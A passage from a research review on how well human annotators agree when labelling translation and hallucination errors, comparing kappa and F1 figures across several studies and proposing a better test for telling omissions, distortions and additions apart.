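Rare categories can have very low agreement simply because there are few instances to agree on. Klubička and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.86 for untranslated words in the output of each of the two older systems, but −0.02 for the neural system. Between them, they marked only six such words in the neural system's output, so one or two disagreements could determine the score.

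Rarity doesn't fully explain low agreement. On the WMT23 translations, annotators marked awkward style and bad grammar more often than omissions but agreed on them less, with an F1 of 0.19 for awkward style and 0.18 for grammar, compared with 0.36 for omissions. It may be easier to agree that something is missing than that something sounds wrong. In the 70-pair collection, F1 was higher for the rare errors in dates (0.25) and currencies (0.23) than for awkward style (0.13). That pattern did not hold on WMT23, where F1 was 0.10 for dates and 0.04 for currencies.

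Researchers often choose difficult examples, which could also lower agreement. FaithBench consists of summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and some of those must be hard for people too. But a question that is hard for a model can be easy for an annotator. HalluScore selected questions that often made models hallucinate, and its annotators agreed almost perfectly. Lommel and colleagues chose sentences with few errors to make annotation easier, but their translators still had a mean kappa of 0.30.

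TRIVIA+ is less clear. Chen and colleagues started with answers that shared very few words with a human-written answer, because they expected more hallucinations among them, but such answers aren't necessarily harder to judge. Document length may matter more. An LLM judge's F1 was 0.71 on documents shorter than 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those longer than 5,000, but this could reflect mistakes in the human labels as well as the judge's own. Measuring the effect of choosing hard cases would require the same people to annotate both selected and randomly chosen examples, which none of these studies did.

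### Can people tell omissions, distortions and additions apart?

None of these studies tested this directly. Several measured agreement for each type separately, with mistranslation standing in for distortion:

| Study and measure | Mistranslation | Omission | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klubička and colleagues, kappa by sentence | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Almaghout and colleagues, WMT23, F1 by span | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
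| Almaghout and colleagues, 70 pairs, F1 by span | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In every row, annotators agreed most on mistranslation, which is unsurprising because it is also the most common of the three error types. Klubička and colleagues' annotators agreed better on additions than on omissions, while the other two groups agreed better on omissions. These results are not good evidence that additions or omissions are inherently harder to label.

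These figures also combine missed errors with disputed labels. If one annotator marks a missing allergy as an omission, agreement on omissions falls by the same amount whether the second annotator overlooks the error or labels it a mistranslation.

Some of the disagreement may be about how to label errors that the annotators agreed were there. Klubička and colleagues' kappa was 0.61 for whether a sentence had any accuracy error, higher than for mistranslation, omission or addition alone. But the annotators may also have found different errors in the same sentence, and the figures can't distinguish these explanations.

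Stymne and Ahrenberg's 80% agreement on four broad classes is encouraging, but it doesn't measure agreement on labels alone, because errors that only one annotator noticed also count as disagreements. Vamvas and Sennrich's linguists agreed far less about error types, but they had more than three types to choose from.

A proper test would show annotators both texts, point out differences that everyone already accepts as errors, and ask only whether each error is an omission, a distortion or an addition. The sample would need enough of each type. Additions made up 0.9% of the errors that Freitag and colleagues' translators marked in Chinese-to-English translations, so a random sample would need about 11,000 errors to include 100 additions. AI-written clinical notes would be a more practical source of omissions because they contain so many, but researchers might still have to plant additions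 to get enough.
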